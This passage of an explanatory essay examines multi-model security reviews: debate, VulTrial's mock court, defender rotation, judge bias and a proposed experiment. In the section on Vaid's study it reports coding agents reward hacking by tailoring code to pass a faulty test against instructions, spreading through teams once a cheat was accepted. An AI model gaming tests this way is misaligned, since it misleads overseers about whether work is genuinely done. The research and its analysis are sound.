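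In a configuration review, models may be able to judge an argument when it points to something they can check. If one model quotes the policy that lets the deployment role attach any role, the others can read it. A claim that the admin port is "probably fine" gives them much less to check. A team that wants a debate could therefore limit it to findings the models disagree on and require each argument to cite a setting. It should also keep each model's original list of findings, so that a true finding isn't lost if the models reject it during the debate.

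### How an accepted mistake spreads

Most of the debate experiments used small or old models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied peer influence on newer ones, mainly GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid gave coding agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

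Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

The timing of a warning made a large difference to its effect. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents went on to cheat if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if a cheat had already been marked as accepted.

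An AI reviewer also failed to stop the cheating. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated anyway. It is hard to say how much of this came from seeing the rejected cheat, because in Vaid's other experiments, between almost none and 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated without seeing one. That rate depended partly on whether the instructions said that code passing the tests would be accepted.

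The effect also varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 30% were cheating on one problem three rounds after a single cheat was planted, while no agent cheated on another problem.

A security team's list of findings resembles Vaid's shared record if reviewers can see which findings others have marked as confirmed or dismissed. His results suggest that these labels could influence reviewers more than a later objection, so reviewers should give their verdicts before seeing any labels. But his agents had a clear rule and broke it to pass a test, and the accepted cheat also showed them how. A reviewer judging the admin port has no faulty test to pass and may not know the answer. The experiments show that a colleague's approved work can change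 what a recent model does, but they don't measure how often a label would change its opinion about a fact.

### Problems that no agent owns

A team of agents can also miss a problem even when no agent argues for the wrong answer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight coders. The study used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, all since overtaken by newer ones. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it was impossible to do both.

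The teams put less weight on safety than single agents did, and using a more capable model did not reliably make a team safer. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

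Several obvious remedies didn't reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another's work, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Naming a lead without the specification was the next best on the sepsis task, but its results were less consistent.

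The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in a statistical analysis of the sepsis runs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts after being told how each run had turned out. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

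A security review has the same problem if the team divides the configuration by file. One model could check the Kubernetes manifests and another the AWS permissions, and each could do its part well. But the danger of the deployment role depends on how other roles are set up, and if the roles are defined in different files, comparing them may not be any model's job. A sensible precaution is to give one model the whole configuration and tell it to look for dangerous combinations, although the study didn't test this on a security review.

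Unlike a review, the sepsis task was a choice between safety and cost with no correct answer, and a safety lead moved the team toward safety. A security lead told only to be careful might similarly report every open port, which would add false positives without finding the deployment role.

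## A mock court with one model defending the code

A second model can restrain a reviewer that reports too much by arguing against its findings. In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) built VulTrial, which does this for source code. They also measured the effects of removing the defending model, training it on examples, and giving it more rounds to argue.

VulTrial works like a court with the code on trial. A model plays each of four roles in turn:

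1. The security researcher acts as prosecutor. It sees only the code at first and lists possible vulnerabilities, with a reason and a likely impact for each.
2. The code author acts as defence lawyer. It sees the code and the researcher's list, and either refutes each finding or accepts it and proposes a fix.
3. The moderator sees the code and both sides' arguments, and writes a neutral summary of each side.
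4. The review board acts as jury. It sees the code, the arguments and the summaries, then decides whether each finding is valid, partially valid or invalid and rates its severity.

VulTrial labels a function vulnerable only if the board judges at least one finding valid, rates it as high severity and recommends an immediate fix. A team more worried about missing vulnerabilities could use a less strict rule.

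In one example, a function failed to check for negative index values, so an attacker could read data that should have been off limits. The researcher reported the flaw and also claimed that the function mishandled some types of data. The defender accepted the flaw and correctly refuted the other claim. The board upheld the flaw but still called the false claim "partially valid", with medium severity, because a future change to the code might cause a problem. The defender's correct argument only weakened the false finding, and the severity threshold kept that finding from counting.

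All four roles ran on the same model, so the researcher and the defender probably shared many blind spots. The model was either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both long out of date, and Widyasari and colleagues later added Llama 3.1 8B. The roles were also fixed, so the study can't show whether rotating the defender would help.

### Pairs of nearly identical functions

The test used PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built because earlier collections contained many wrong labels and duplicates. It has 435 pairs of C and C++ functions. One function in each pair is vulnerable and the other is safe, but they share at least 80% of their text, so a reviewer can't do well by flagging everything that looks risky. For each pair, a reviewer can label both functions correctly, call both vulnerable, call both safe, or reverse the labels.

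| Version, all with GPT-4o | Both correct | Reversed | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 9.20% | 6.67% | 9.89% | 74.26% |
| VulTrial | 18.62% | 11.49% | 41.15% | 28.74% |
| VulTrial, fine-tuned defender | 11.95% | 6.90% | 8.97% | 72.18% |
| VulTrial, fine-tuned moderator | 22.07% | 11.72% | 35.40% | 30.80% |
| VulTrial, fine-tuned moderator, no defender | 14.48% | 9.89% | 63.68% | 11.95% |

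The best version of VulTrial could tell the two functions in a pair apart to some extent, but not well. It gave them different verdicts in 147 pairs, with 96 right and 51 the wrong way round. A reviewer that couldn't tell the functions apart would on average produce equal numbers of each. Across all pairs, it got 22.07% fully correct, below the 25% expected from flipping a fair coin for each function. That comparison is less fair because a model usually gives two similar functions the same verdict, which leaves fewer pairs in which it could be right about both.

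Even this result is slightly inflated, because Widyasari and colleagues tried eight combinations of ordinary and fine-tuned roles and chose the best one on the same pairs they used to score it.

The conference abstract of *Let the Trial Begin* reports that ordinary VulTrial labelled 41 more pairs correctly than GPT-4o alone. VulTrial also labelled 21 more pairs the wrong way round, so about half of the gain could come from giving the two items in a pair different verdicts more often. The problem is worse for the claim that a court of GPT-3.5 models beats GPT-4o for less money. The court cost $7.46 for the whole test and labelled 68 pairs (15.63%) correctly, compared with $8.10 and 9.20% for GPT-4o alone. But it also labelled 62 pairs the wrong way round, which makes its result hard to distinguish from guessing.

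The scoring also ignores the reason for a verdict. A vulnerable function counts as correctly labelled if the board upholds any serious finding, even one unrelated to the real flaw. With GPT-4o, the researcher raised about four findings per function, so there were several chances for an unrelated finding to produce the correct label.

A team could build similar pairs from its own configuration. For the example service, one copy could have the load balancer in verify mode, and the other could have it in passthrough mode with nothing behind it to check the certificate. A reviewer that reports the admin port in both copies, or in neither, isn't taking account of the load balancer's mode.

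### Removing the defender

When Widyasari and colleagues removed the defender from the best version, the share of fully correct pairs fell from 22.07% to 14.48%, and the share of pairs in which the court called both functions vulnerable rose from 35.40% to 63.68%. The board could still read the code, but with only the prosecution's case to consider, it usually accepted at least one serious finding.

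The four outcomes also show that the court missed more flaws with a defender. It flagged 57% of the vulnerable functions and 47% of the safe ones, compared with 78% and 74% without a defender. The defender's main effect was therefore to make the court flag less code of both kinds. It may also have helped the court tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, since correct pairs outnumbered reversed ones by 45 with the defender and by 20 without it. Chance could explain part of that difference.

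Whether a defender is worth having depends on how rare real flaws are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and the same rates apply. Without the defender, a team would find about 21 more vulnerable functions but would also have to check about 238 more safe ones, or between 11 and 12 for each extra flaw. The real number is probably lower, because ordinary safe code should be easier to clear than a near-copy of vulnerable code. Some teams would accept the extra checking for a system that holds customer data.

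The ordinary defender could not reliably decide cases alone. In another version, Widyasari and colleagues removed the moderator and the board and labelled a function vulnerable if the defender accepted any finding. Both functions were labelled vulnerable in 93.56% of pairs, because the defender accepted at least one finding about nearly every function.

GPTLens, an older system in the same test, has a similar weakness. One role proposes flaws and a critic scores them, and a score of at least 5 out of 9 makes the function vulnerable. The critic's instructions tell it to be harsh, but with GPT-4o the median score was 6.75. The formula also makes it easy to pass:

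score = 0.5 × correctness + 0.25 × severity + 0.25 × profitability

If the critic gave a finding 3 for correctness but 9 each for severity and profitability to an attacker, the total would be 6. The function would count as vulnerable even though the critic thought the finding was probably wrong.

### A defender trained to refute

The ordinary defender accepted about two findings for every one it refuted. Widyasari and colleagues tried to improve it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on example answers for 50 pairs of functions. GPT-4o wrote these answers from prompts that included the correct label and a description of the known flaw. The researchers then removed the label and description from the training data.

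The fine-tuned defender refuted about four findings for every one it accepted. Compared with ordinary VulTrial, the share of pairs in which the court called both functions safe rose from 28.74% to 72.18%, and the share of fully correct pairs fell from 18.62% to 11.95%. (The test without a defender used a different baseline, the version with a fine-tuned moderator.) The court caught 21% of the vulnerable functions, down from 60%, and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones, down from 53%. GPT-4o alone had caught 19% and wrongly flagged 17%, so the court with this defender performed almost the same as the single model.

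The examples may explain this. When GPT-4o wrote them, it knew which functions were safe and could confidently reject every claim about those. The fine-tuned defender learned to reject claims in the same way, but without knowing which functions were safe.

The fine-tuned defender refuted four findings out of five, including too many of the true ones. The overall rate was not obviously too high. Half the functions were safe, and the researcher made about four claims about each function, so most of the claims were probably false and a perfect defender would also have refuted most of them. A team therefore can't judge a defender by how often it objects. It needs a set of findings that it has already checked, so that it can count separately how many true and false ones the defender dismisses. In the example service, an overzealous defender might dismiss the finding about the deployment role along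 with the one about the admin port, because the argument that deployment needs those permissions sounds reasonable.

The effect of a defender also depends on how the system settles a disagreement that remains after the last round. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tested this on PrimeVul with a later debate system, ReasonVul. When the models still disagreed, calling the code safe raised the share of pairs judged correctly by 4.14 percentage points compared with following the majority. This rule would be risky in a configuration review, because a single defender that kept disagreeing could get the deployment role marked safe. A person should review the disputed finding instead.

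Widyasari and colleagues also credit the moderator with a large effect, but that result is doubtful. Their preprint reports only 7.36% fully correct pairs without a moderator. All four percentages for this version are identical to those for the version in which the researcher, defender and moderator were all fine-tuned, so one set is probably a copying error. The numbers look more like those of a court with a fine-tuned defender, because they include a 77.70% rate of calling both functions safe, and every version with a fine-tuned defender did so in more than 70% of pairs. If they do belong to that version, the real result without a moderator is missing, and the moderator's contribution is unknown.

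### More rounds of argument

In the experiments so far, each side spoke once. In the version with the fine-tuned moderator, Widyasari and colleagues also let the researcher, defender and moderator repeat their exchange before the board gave its verdict.

| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 22.07% | 20.00% | 18.62% |
| Reversed | 11.72% | 12.18% | 11.49% |
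| Both called vulnerable | 35.40% | 39.77% | 44.60% |
| Both called safe | 30.80% | 28.05% | 25.29% |
| Findings per function, latest round | 4.22 | 3.55 | 3.43 |
| Findings accepted per refutation, latest round | 1.73 | 2.5 | 3 |

This experiment directly measured how two opposing reviewers moved toward agreement. In 30.88% of cases, the researcher withdrew a finding after the defender disputed it, even though both were reading the same function throughout and neither had received new evidence. Some withdrawals must have been right, because many of the findings were false. The study doesn't report how many true findings the researcher withdrew, so it is unclear how much of the movement was consensus drift and how much was a response to good arguments.

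The researchers say that the defender also became more willing to accept findings, but the ratio doesn't establish this. In the first round, there were 4.22 findings per function and the ratio was 1.73 to 1, so the defender accepted about 2.7 and refuted 1.5. In the third round, it accepted about 2.6 and refuted 0.9. The ratio rose because fewer disputed findings remained, as one would expect if the researcher had withdrawn them.

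The court wrongly flagged 56% of the safe functions after three rounds, up from 47% after one, even though withdrawing disputed findings should have reduced false positives. The share of vulnerable functions it caught rose less, from 57% to 63%. Perhaps the board was more easily convinced when most of the remaining findings had the support of both sides. In the three-round version, the board also upheld a finding despite the defender's refutation in 100 of 868 functions, and some of those decisions may have been wrong too.

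The number of fully correct pairs fell by 15, out of 435 pairs in total. When Widyasari and colleagues ran VulTrial three times, the standard deviation was only 0.7, presumably in percentage points, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the fall. The fall might still be smaller or larger with a different set of functions. On general questions, Yao and colleagues recommended stopping a debate after two or three rounds, but here one round was best.

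### The court as one stage of a pipeline

Singapore Management University and the government agency GovTech have built the mock court into a working pipeline for finding vulnerabilities, described in *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). By March 2026, the pipeline had analysed code from more than 127,000 open-source repositories and found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the developers confirmed and fixed. Of these, 118 have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities.

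The pipeline first compares each function with a database of vulnerable ones, and a language model checks any match. If the model confirms the match, the pipeline flags the function without a trial. A second model, trained for screening, discards the remaining functions that it classifies as safe. The rest go to the court, which makes the final decision for open-source code. When an organisation uses the pipeline on its own code, another stage learns from the false positives in that code.

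The 203 vulnerabilities are good evidence for the pipeline as a whole but weak evidence about the court. Some may never have reached it, because the database had already produced a match. Zhang and colleagues argue that the debate counters a single model's confirmation bias and produces more robust judgments, but they don't report how many of the 203 went through the court, how many real flaws it dismissed, or what the pipeline would have found without it. For evidence about the roles, they cite VulTrial's experiments.

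Those experiments allow a rough estimate of what a court adds after a filter. In a balanced test, the screening model kept just over 77% of vulnerable functions and 20% of safe ones. If the best version of VulTrial then judged these functions with the same error rates as on PrimeVul, and independently of the filter, about 44% of all vulnerable functions and 9% of all safe ones would remain. If one function in ten was vulnerable, precision would rise only from about 30% to 34%, while recall would fall from 77% to 44%. TitanCA may do considerably better than this, because PrimeVul's pairs are unusually hard and GPT-4o is old.

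Zhang and colleagues accept some loss of recall because developers who receive too many false warnings start to ignore all warnings. Their preferred score weights precision about three times as heavily as recall. They first ran the court in parallel with the screening model, but this proved wasteful because the court makes several model calls for each function, so they moved it last to save money.

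A team reviewing one configuration has far fewer findings than a system that monitors 127,000 repositories, so it can send every finding to a defending model and have an engineer check the argument behind each dismissal.

Giving a model better information about the code may help more than improving the argument between models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built VulTriage, which gives a model a description of how control and data move through the code, examples of similar vulnerabilities and a summary of the code's purpose. It labelled 147 PrimeVul pairs correctly, compared with 96 for the best version of VulTrial. The two systems may have used models of different strength, so the extra context may not account for the whole gap.

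The current VulTrial tool from Liu and Widyasari combines the two approaches. It keeps the four roles and adds assistants that search the rest of the codebase for evidence. It can run on Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok models. With similar access to the AWS settings, a defender in a configuration review could look up the load balancer's mode and quote it.

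## Whether rotating the defender produces real challenge

VulTrial kept the same model as defender throughout. A team with several models could instead rotate the role with each finding or round, so that one model's habits don't determine which findings are dismissed. No published experiment isolates the effect of rotation in a security review. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, lists six works that set attackers against defenders, but a study can use both roles without rotating them. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed which model filled which role, mostly on general questions.

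### Changing which model fills a role

*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a debate in which an affirmative side proposes an answer, a negative side refutes it and a moderator decides. Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral Large, all now dated, filled these roles on 448 graduate-level science questions.

| Models in the three roles | Accuracy |
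|---|---|
| Pixtral in every role | 44.64% |
| Nova in every role | 52.46% |
| Claude in every role | 54.24% |
| Random assignment, three draws | 50.67%, 52.23%, 55.58% |
| Models chosen for each question | 59.15% |

The random assignments averaged 52.8%, better than the 50.4% average for using a single model in every role but worse than using Claude in every role. Mixing models therefore protected against choosing a bad one, but didn't reliably beat the best one. The models were mixed but not rotated, since each random assignment stayed the same for the whole test.

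The last row comes closer to rotation because the roles could change with every question. Each model drafted a response for each role, all the models scored the drafts, and the model with the highest-scoring draft got the role. But the scores partly rewarded correct reasoning, so the procedure may have picked the right answer before the debate began. It also needed nine drafts and 27 scores per question, and the study doesn't report what the same effort would have achieved without roles.

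Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found that the choice of models to argue each side may hardly matter. In their system, an advocate and a challenger each propose quoted evidence about a claim. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing who proposed it or for which side, and a program derives the verdict. Across six assignments of open-weight models to these roles, the outcome depended on the auditor's model and barely changed with the models that proposed the evidence. Using a larger auditor, or one from another family, didn't make the system's decided verdicts more reliable.

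If a security review works the same way, rotating the defender will change little as long as one model makes every decision. The comparison is imperfect because the challenger never saw the advocate's case, whereas a defender replies to a specific finding. All the roles also read the same fixed evidence. *CART* (2026), which tested combinations of models in two roles in a search for unsafe behaviour in language models, found that the challenger's quality drove most discoveries. CART's challenger creates new tests, so its ability affects what the other role sees. The choice of defender may similarly matter more if the defender can look up settings that nobody else has read.

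### What rotation averages out

The best evidence for rotation concerns judges. Some models give consistently higher scores than others, and asking the same judge more questions doesn't correct this. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, compared choosing a judge at random for each answer with taking the judges strictly in turn. Suppose a test has *n* questions with *B* judgements each. Let *g* be the variance between a model's answers to the same question, *j* the variance in the judges' average strictness, and *e* the remaining noise. Leaving aside differences between the questions, the variance of the average score with random judges is

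(*g* + *j* + *e*) / (*n* × *B*),

and with strict rotation it is

(*g* + *e*) / (*n* × *B*).

Rotation uses each judge equally often, so the strict and lenient ones cancel out. A test of this used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a general conversation benchmark with five judgements per question. Using one judge put a different model first from the full panel's choice 51% of the time, compared with 33% for random judges and 20% for rotating judges.

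Zhu and colleagues point out that rotation cancels only each judge's average difference from the panel. If all five judges are too lenient, the average is too lenient as well. Rotation also doesn't remove the error from a judge that is harsh only on certain kinds of question.

A further difficulty is that a benchmark score is an average, while a security review needs the right verdict on each finding. Suppose model A, when defending, wrongly persuades the judge to drop 10% of true findings, B 20% and C 60%. Out of 30 true findings, the review would lose 3 with A as the permanent defender, 6 with B and 18 with C. If the models took turns and each defended on 10 findings, it would lose 9. The team avoids the worst result without knowing which model to distrust, but it does worse than with A or B alone. Whether the review keeps an important finding, such as the deployment role, also depends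 on which model is defending when that finding comes up.

Rotation by round avoids this because every model defends every finding. If the team drops a finding only when all three defences succeed, and the models err independently, it loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 1.2%, of the true findings. But suppose A, B and C correctly clear 80%, 70% and 90% of the false positives. About half of the false positives would then stay on the list, compared with a fifth when the role rotates by finding. Voting has the same trade-off, but rotation by round also needs three defences per finding instead of one. As with voting, shared errors would push the loss of true findings above 1.2%.

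### Models that abandon the role

Rotation also depends on each model playing the part it is given. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models drafted a constitution while playing personas, one of which was assigned to be an adversary. A Z-AI model in that role voted against provisions 94% of the time, while a Mistral model never did in four sessions. Rotating the defender among such models would mean that some findings were strongly challenged and others were not challenged.

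Dietrich (2026) measured this more closely in *When Roles Fail*. His system rates political statements using three advocates: critical, balanced and charitable. The charitable advocate must look for the valid core of a statement, even when an attached fact-check contradicts the statement. On 30 English statements with five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed in this role 39% of the time and Mistral Large 67%. With an earlier prompt that gave the fact-check priority over the role, Claude stayed in the role only 10% of the time.

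The facts largely determined whether a model kept to its role. Claude, in the charitable role, was charitable every time it rated a statement as factually sound and never when it rated the statement as distorted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the critical role, stayed critical of 78% of the statements it rated as distorted but of none of the 56 it rated as neutral or better. This pattern is partly circular because the advocates gave the ratings themselves, and a model that rates a statement poorly is likely to write about it critically too.

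Dietrich says that Claude tended to switch to the opposing side, while Mistral abandoned its role without reversing it, but the published figures show a difference of degree. Claude's text argued against the statement in about 62% of its failures and Mistral's in 31%. Mistral Large also classified the texts, including its own, which may have helped its score.

In a security review, a defender is often right to leave its role. One that always stayed in role would defend the publicly readable bucket as firmly as the guarded port. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model drafting the negative side agreed with the affirmative's answer and got a low score for failing to oppose it. The low score was useful because the affirmative was wrong, but the same rule against conceding would penalise a defender for accepting a true finding.

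A useful defender concedes true findings and contests false ones, and how a team presents the findings may affect whether it does. In Dietrich's system, the models received the fact-check as established fact and tended to follow it instead of their role. If a team tells the defender that the admin port is a confirmed weakness, the defender may concede without looking at the load balancer. Presenting each finding as an unverified claim is safer.

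### Assigned and authentic dissent

Research on people distinguishes a devil's advocate, whom the group assigns to disagree, from an authentic dissenter, who really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that authentic dissent did more to improve a group's thinking than role-played dissent.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) summarises management research in which assigned opposition led to more creative and higher-quality decisions. It also reports that people can struggle to argue for something they don't believe, which makes their objections superficial. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) adds that people assigned to dissent risk ostracism when they challenge powerful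 colleagues.

Models don't risk ostracism, but they too seem to argue less well for an assigned view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had already given. This suggests choosing a defender from the models that cleared the setting in their independent review, since those models disagreed before anyone assigned them to. This requires each model to record a verdict on every setting it examines. Otherwise, a model that judged the admin port safe looks the same as one that never considered it.

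Some of the benefit of a devil's advocate may come from the procedure rather than the opponent. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to revise a proposal. One group reflected alone, one followed written steps for considering conflicting interests, and one received objections from an AI agent. The second and third groups both reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than the first. The written steps closely followed the agent's instructions. The study measured how people revise designs, not whether they reach correct verdicts, but a security team could try something similar. Each reviewer could write the best case that the configuration is safe before reporting a finding, which would achieve one aim of rotation without a separate defender.

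### Why a false defence is easy to accept

A defence is a claim that something is safe, and models appear to check such claims less carefully than claims of danger. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. They attached notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and some were false alarms that an existing check was missing. They compared each kind with true notes about the same operations.

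The model deepseek-chat detected 64% of the vulnerable functions when given false assurances, down from 75% with true notes. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

The researchers then tested seven more models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations in the study. Two exceptions to the general pattern were qwen-plus, which disputed assurances more often than alarms, and Kimi K2.6, which flagged so many functions that neither kind of false note affected its results.

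The models could often have caught the false assurances. When asked in a separate call only whether each claim was true, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so its main failing during the audit was that it didn't check. The gap was wider for whole functions, which often had several false notes. Of 57 pairs, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 and every false alarm in 48. A single assurance that the model fails to refute may be enough to hide a flaw. Liu and Gao ran this test on only one model.

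Several simple remedies failed. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but on new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the relevant line of code next to each note didn't help either, even when the line contradicted the note. The most promising remedy was to check every claim in a separate call and show the auditor which ones the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Detection by qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

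These notes came from a tool and concerned code, so the effect may differ in size for a defender's claims about a configuration. But there is a similar risk that a judge may check the finding carefully and then accept the defence without checking it. Speaking order could add to this risk, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, and a defender naturally speaks second.

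Requiring a defender to cite a setting is therefore only a first step, since the judge may not read the citation critically. A person or a separate model call has to compare the citation with the configuration. The team shouldn't use that model call to dismiss findings, though, because Liu and Gao's checker wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings, but only 2% of the true statements that a check was present.

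### A rotation on the example service

Suppose models A, B and C have reviewed the example service separately. The team wants to rotate the role of defender from one finding to the next, and no model may defend against its own finding.

| Finding | Reported by | Possible defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged container | A, B, C | None |
| Service account with full rights | A, B | C |
| Bucket readable by any AWS customer | B, C | A |
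| Admin port open to the internet | A, C | B |
| Deployment role can attach any role | C | A or B |

The rule leaves no model to defend the container, because all three reported it. The team could add a fourth model, but checking the evidence directly may be simpler.

B defends the admin port well. It argues that the port requires a client certificate, and cites the line that puts the load balancer in verify mode and the list of trusted certificates, which contains only the team's own. Another model can read both and confirm that they apply to this port. An engineer can then try to connect without a certificate.

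The finding about the bucket should stand. A's defence is that the bucket "probably holds nothing sensitive", but it cites no setting, and the configuration doesn't record what the files contain. Even if the claim is true today, someone could add a sensitive file tomorrow.

Citing AWS's default on access lists would have been more misleading, because the citation would be accurate. To catch that error, the checker has to compare the defence with both the AWS documentation and this configuration.

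C finds nothing that limits the service account and concedes. The instructions should explicitly allow C to concede, or it may invent an argument to fill its turn.

The deployment role is the hardest case because only C reported it, so any defender will be a model that didn't. If A examined the role and judged it harmless, A really disagrees with C and may have a reason worth considering. If A overlooked the role, the rule has assigned the defence to a model that may not understand the danger. A would probably argue that deployment needs these permissions, which wouldn't refute the finding.

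The rotation also leaves no neutral model to judge the dispute. A and C reported the admin port and B defends it, so a fourth model or a person has to decide. Pavlíček and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of judge may matter more than the choice of defender.

Rotating the defender keeps one model's leniency or stubbornness in that role from affecting every finding, and makes each model argue for safety on some of them. It can't supply missing information, so if nobody provides the file showing which powerful roles trust the service that runs functions, all three models will have to guess. It also can't remove errors the models share. If they all take Authenticated Users to mean the company's own staff, none of them will report the bucket open to that group, and it will never be debated.

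### A defender that has to change the system

In all these examples, the defender wins by persuading a judge. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the attacker breaks into a running program and reports the file and code involved, and the cause. The defender repairs the code and restarts the program, and the attacker tries again, for up to five rounds. A defence counts as successful only if the attack fails and the program still works.

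The test covered ten vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program, with Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and defender. The success rate reached 80% in the third round and 90%, or nine of the ten, in the fifth. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated, repairs stopped attacks by breaking the service at a rate of up to 60%. This never happened in the attack-and-repair system.

The experiment was small, and it doesn't show which part of the procedure produced the result. Huang and colleagues say that no services broke because the attacker's reports were precise, but a cooperative tester might have written equally precise ones. Because the same model attacks and defends, the attacker may also never try a weakness that the defender doesn't recognise. The roles didn't rotate. A later experiment could have a different model attack after each repair, which might be more useful than rotating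 the defender because a new attacker could find a route that the first one missed.

This approach suits configurations well because fixing one setting often leaves another way in. For example, after the container loses its privileged option, an attacker can still get in through the service account. A written defence of that repair might sound convincing, but the second attack would show that the repair was incomplete. The service must also keep working, because otherwise a defender could make the deployment role safe by removing all its permissions, and the team couldn't deploy anything. A team should run these attacks on a copy of the system that has the same roles, network rules and defaults as the original.

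A failed attack is stronger evidence than an argument, but it doesn't prove that a setting is safe, because the attacker may have lacked the skill or the time. A successful attack, however, disproves the defence, whatever the judge thought of it.

### An experiment that would isolate rotation

In a decisive experiment, researchers would build pairs of configurations that differ in one detail, planting a known weakness in one copy and leaving the other with a setting that looks dangerous but is adequately guarded. One pair might differ only in the load balancer's mode. In another, one copy would let the service that runs functions assume a powerful role, and the other would not. The researchers should test both copies in each pair to confirm that only the weak one is exploitable.

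The experiment would then cross three kinds of defence with two choices of models.

| | Copies of one model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | The judge sees only the findings | The same |
| Fixed defender | One copy defends every finding | Each model takes a turn as permanent defender for the whole test |
| Rotating defender | The role passes to a copy that did not make the finding | The role passes to a model that did not make the finding |

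All conditions should use the same frozen list of findings, so that differences in the initial search don't affect the result. The judge should be a separate model and stay the same throughout. In the condition without a defender, the judge should reconsider each finding until it has used as many model calls as the other conditions. Otherwise, an effect of extra computation could be mistaken for a benefit of the defender.

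The different-model column needs all three fixed defenders, because how good rotation looks depends on the strength of the defender it is compared with. If the models take turns at random and start a new session for each finding, the expected result is the average of the three fixed conditions, since one model still makes one defence against each finding. Researchers can calculate that average without running the rotation. They need to test whether anything changes when a model can't defend against its own finding, or when several models defend against the same finding in successive rounds.

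The column with copies of one model helps explain any gain. If passing the defender role to a new copy helps as much as passing it to a different model, the benefit comes from separating the defender from the original finding, and a team could get the same benefit with a single model.

Other debate studies suggest further controls. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave its debaters explicit opposing statements, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward the same position. It also had both sides write at the same time and swapped the order of their arguments. A security experiment could take these precautions in one version and allow concessions in another, to test whether forced opposition does more harm than good. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) kept each model in the same role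 for a given topic when it changed the language, so that a change of speaker couldn't explain the result. Similarly, researchers should keep the same defender for each finding when they change something else, such as the wording of the instructions.

Every condition also needs several runs. *CART* attributed 20.5% of the variation in its results to the pairing of challenger and judge, but had only one run for each pairing, so it couldn't separate this effect from chance. Researchers would also need about 290 weaknesses per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share that survive the defence. If they used the same weaknesses in both conditions and the verdict changed on a fifth of them, about 155 would be enough. Weaknesses in the same configuration may be related, so the real requirement is probably higher.

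As with VulTrial, the main measure should compare correct pairs with reversed ones. Rotation has produced real challenge if it helps the review both keep more real weaknesses and clear more guarded settings. If one result improves while the other worsens by a similar amount, rotation has only changed how readily the judge dismisses findings.

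## The OpenSSL flaw that ten reviewers confirmed and one test refuted

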